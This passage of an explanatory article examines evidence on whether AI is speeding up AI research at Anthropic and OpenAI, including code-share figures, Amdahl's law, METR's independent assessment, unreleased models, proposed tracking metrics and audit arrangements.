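The Google figure comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The two companies may have different rules for counting AI suggestions that engineers have rewritten, so the figures don't show that Anthropic has automated more of its programming than Google has. AI's share of code can also rise without engineers handing over any work. If an engineer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 400 lines of extra tests, AI has written 80% of the code. Redwood Research guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

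OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached a goal it had set the previous autumn, to have an automated research intern by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that works under a person's direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, so the announcement is hard to compare with other companies' reports.

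OpenAI's figures on use are more concrete but measure progress less directly. By mid-August, the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, while the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) concludes that a few people are comfortable directing many agents and most use them sparingly. The ratio of 3.1 to 1 measures how long agents run, and it would halve if they did the same work twice as fast. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a great deal too, which allows more experiments with or without agents.

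Researchers had begun to post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main channels for technical help, and one support team stopped holding office hours. This evidence is more convincing than survey answers because nobody posted the requests to measure AI, which makes them harder to inflate. However, they cover only troubleshooting, and OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to keep up with its figures on agents.

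### Why a share of work is not a rate of progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI makes eight of them go ten times as fast. Those eight days shrink to 0.8, but the other two remain, so the project takes 2.8 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

where S is the overall speed-up, f is the share of the original time that AI affects and k is how much faster that share becomes. With f at 0.8, even infinitely fast AI gives a speed-up of only five.

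If the 26% of work that Claude leads went ten times as fast and nothing else changed, research would go 1.3 times as fast. If Claude also doubled the speed of the 64% on which it collaborates, research would go 2.2 times as fast, and most of the gain would come from work that the 26% figure leaves out. The index isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, because it doesn't measure speed and its percentages may not match the share of time each task used to take.

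Human review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produced so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing goals may be another bottleneck. Anthropic reports that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls far short of them in deciding what to work on. At OpenAI, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

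Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in code output for the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, has examined what such a rise implies when work other than coding is the bottleneck. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and each advance needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding became instant, researchers could spend all their time on the other work and make twice as many advances, which would take only twice as much code. For code output to rise eightfold under the same assumption, coding would have had to take at least seven-eighths of their time.

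If coding took less than that, much of the new code must be for things researchers would not have bothered to write before. They may test many more ideas without finding more good ones. Kwa presents the model as a personal view and says others at METR disagree with it.

Researchers disagree even more about how much a gain in individual productivity speeds up progress. Progress also needs computing power for experiments, and researchers who work faster don't automatically get more of it. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that the pace of AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies a figure of around eight. Anthropic thought doubling the pace would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed.

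This disagreement makes staff surveys almost useless for measuring pace. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a 12-fold gain means 2.9 times faster progress by Redwood Research's guess, 2.3 times by the AI Futures figure and 1.6 times by Anthropic's. The 12-fold estimate may itself be far too high.

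### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

For most of 2026, Anthropic held that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. In May, METR reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report's case rested partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could fully automate it.

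The next report, in August, stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. The central estimate in that version was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It was therefore accurate to say that the factor was below two, but someone who read only the public version could easily have assumed it was 1.3.

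A factor near two also put Anthropic close to its own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Naam's reading of OpenAI's chart of research tasks is a different kind of contrary evidence, suggesting that agents improved slowly on real research work. But researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and if they choose harder ones as agents improve, success rates can stay level even though the agents are getting better. METR avoids this problem by using fixed tasks.

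### What METR found inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Argentine news site Infobae gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

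The main figure that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Globaia reports two interpretations. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its fast growth since then was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, those models look too strong and 1.4 is too low. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the speed-up look larger than it was.

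METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone. For a twofold acceleration, AI's part is a factor of 1.8 if the gains add and 1.7 (2^0.8) if they multiply. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the 80% estimate.

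Outsiders can't check that share, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used that right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. Before METR had reached any conclusions, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster, which would add to the risks METR worries about. This concern is reasonable, but it gives a company the most reason to withhold the evidence that would best explain a change of pace.

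The assessment also can't show whether AI has started a feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces still better ones. The past year would have brought two years of progress at the old pace whether the new pace was constant at twice the old one or doubled during the year, from 1.4 to 2.8 times the old one. A handful of uncertain benchmark scores within one year can't distinguish these cases. In 2027, the constant pace would bring another two years of progress, while a pace that kept doubling each year would bring about four. The AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years of progress if there is a loop.

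The result still surprised professional forecasters. Three months earlier, even the forecaster at the AI Futures Project who expected the fastest progress had given a pace like this less than a 4% chance.

### Models missing from public charts

Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single large step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

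OpenAI has unreleased models too. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In early October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by another unreleased model. A chart of models by release date leaves out both, although both show what the company could already build. The gap between what companies can build and what they release isn't entirely new, since METR's data included an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022.

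A constant delay between training and release does little harm to a measure of pace, because it shifts the trend line to the right without changing its slope. A delay that grows or shrinks does more harm because it changes the slope. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year. If the delay grows from one month to four over a year of training, the company releases that year's progress over 15 months, and the public sees a gain of 12 points a year. If the delay shrinks from four months to one, the same progress appears over nine months and looks like 20 points a year. Safety tests, competition and the wish to keep a good research tool in-house can all change the delay.

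Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, seven points above GPT-6 Astra's score in September. At 14 points a year, a seven-point gain should take six months. The jump may reflect faster research, a shorter wait before release or just a strong model. Epoch AI's recalculations of the whole index can also shift scores by a few points. Training dates would help show whether the wait before release had shortened, but companies rarely publish them.

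When universities did most AI research, publication also lagged behind discovery, because journals and conferences took months to review papers. But academics built their careers on publishing and had little reason to keep a record-breaking system secret.

### Metrics, evaluators and audits

Chan and colleagues, most of them from the research organisation GovAI, propose 14 metrics for following the automation of AI research. These five bear most directly on pace or on whether people can keep up with it:

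| Metric | What it would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Whether methods are improving faster, apart from larger training runs | Companies may need to train or test extra models |
| Results of people, AI, and both together on the same tasks | How much AI adds to researchers' work | Trials are expensive, and participants differ from one to the next |
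| How researchers spend their time | Which work has become the bottleneck | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | The share also rises when a company trains larger models |
| Defects in work that AI produced | Whether human review is keeping up | Companies must label and follow each piece of work |

The R&D Automation Index doesn't measure the share f in Amdahl's law, but time records would provide it. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly.

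Companies have carried out some items on this list. OpenAI published success rates on research tasks, and Anthropic published how it used its computing power in one week of July. Safety received about 6% of the compute for AI research, or 12% when counting only the compute used by AI doing the research itself. One week is too short to show a trend. Both companies drew on tools from Epoch AI, which hoped to give developers a common vocabulary. But Anthropic applied only Epoch AI's automation scale, using its own task categories, while OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to sort the text its agents write, so the results still aren't comparable.

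Outside evaluators can find things that a company's own publications leave out. For example, readers learned that Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" meant an estimate just below two only because METR had seen the private report. But Anthropic had invited METR and could decide what METR published. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know where they have to rely on METR's judgement.

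Anthropic has promised to go further by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company. They would have access to systems and data comparable to employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Evaluators who stayed for years could record when each model finished training and apply the same tests throughout, which isn't possible in an 11-week visit. McCandlish described METR's assessment as separate from this plan.

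All of this remains voluntary, and a company could stop after a bad year. An audit law could require every developer to use the same definitions and show auditors evidence that it wants to keep from the public. OpenAI supports a legal duty to track progress towards AI that improves itself and publish the results. The Trump administration has instead encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, ETV Bharat reports.

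Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and governments could publish industry-wide totals. That would partly address McCandlish's objection, because a total doesn't reveal how any one company speeds up its research. This works less well when only a few companies are at the frontier. If only two reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.
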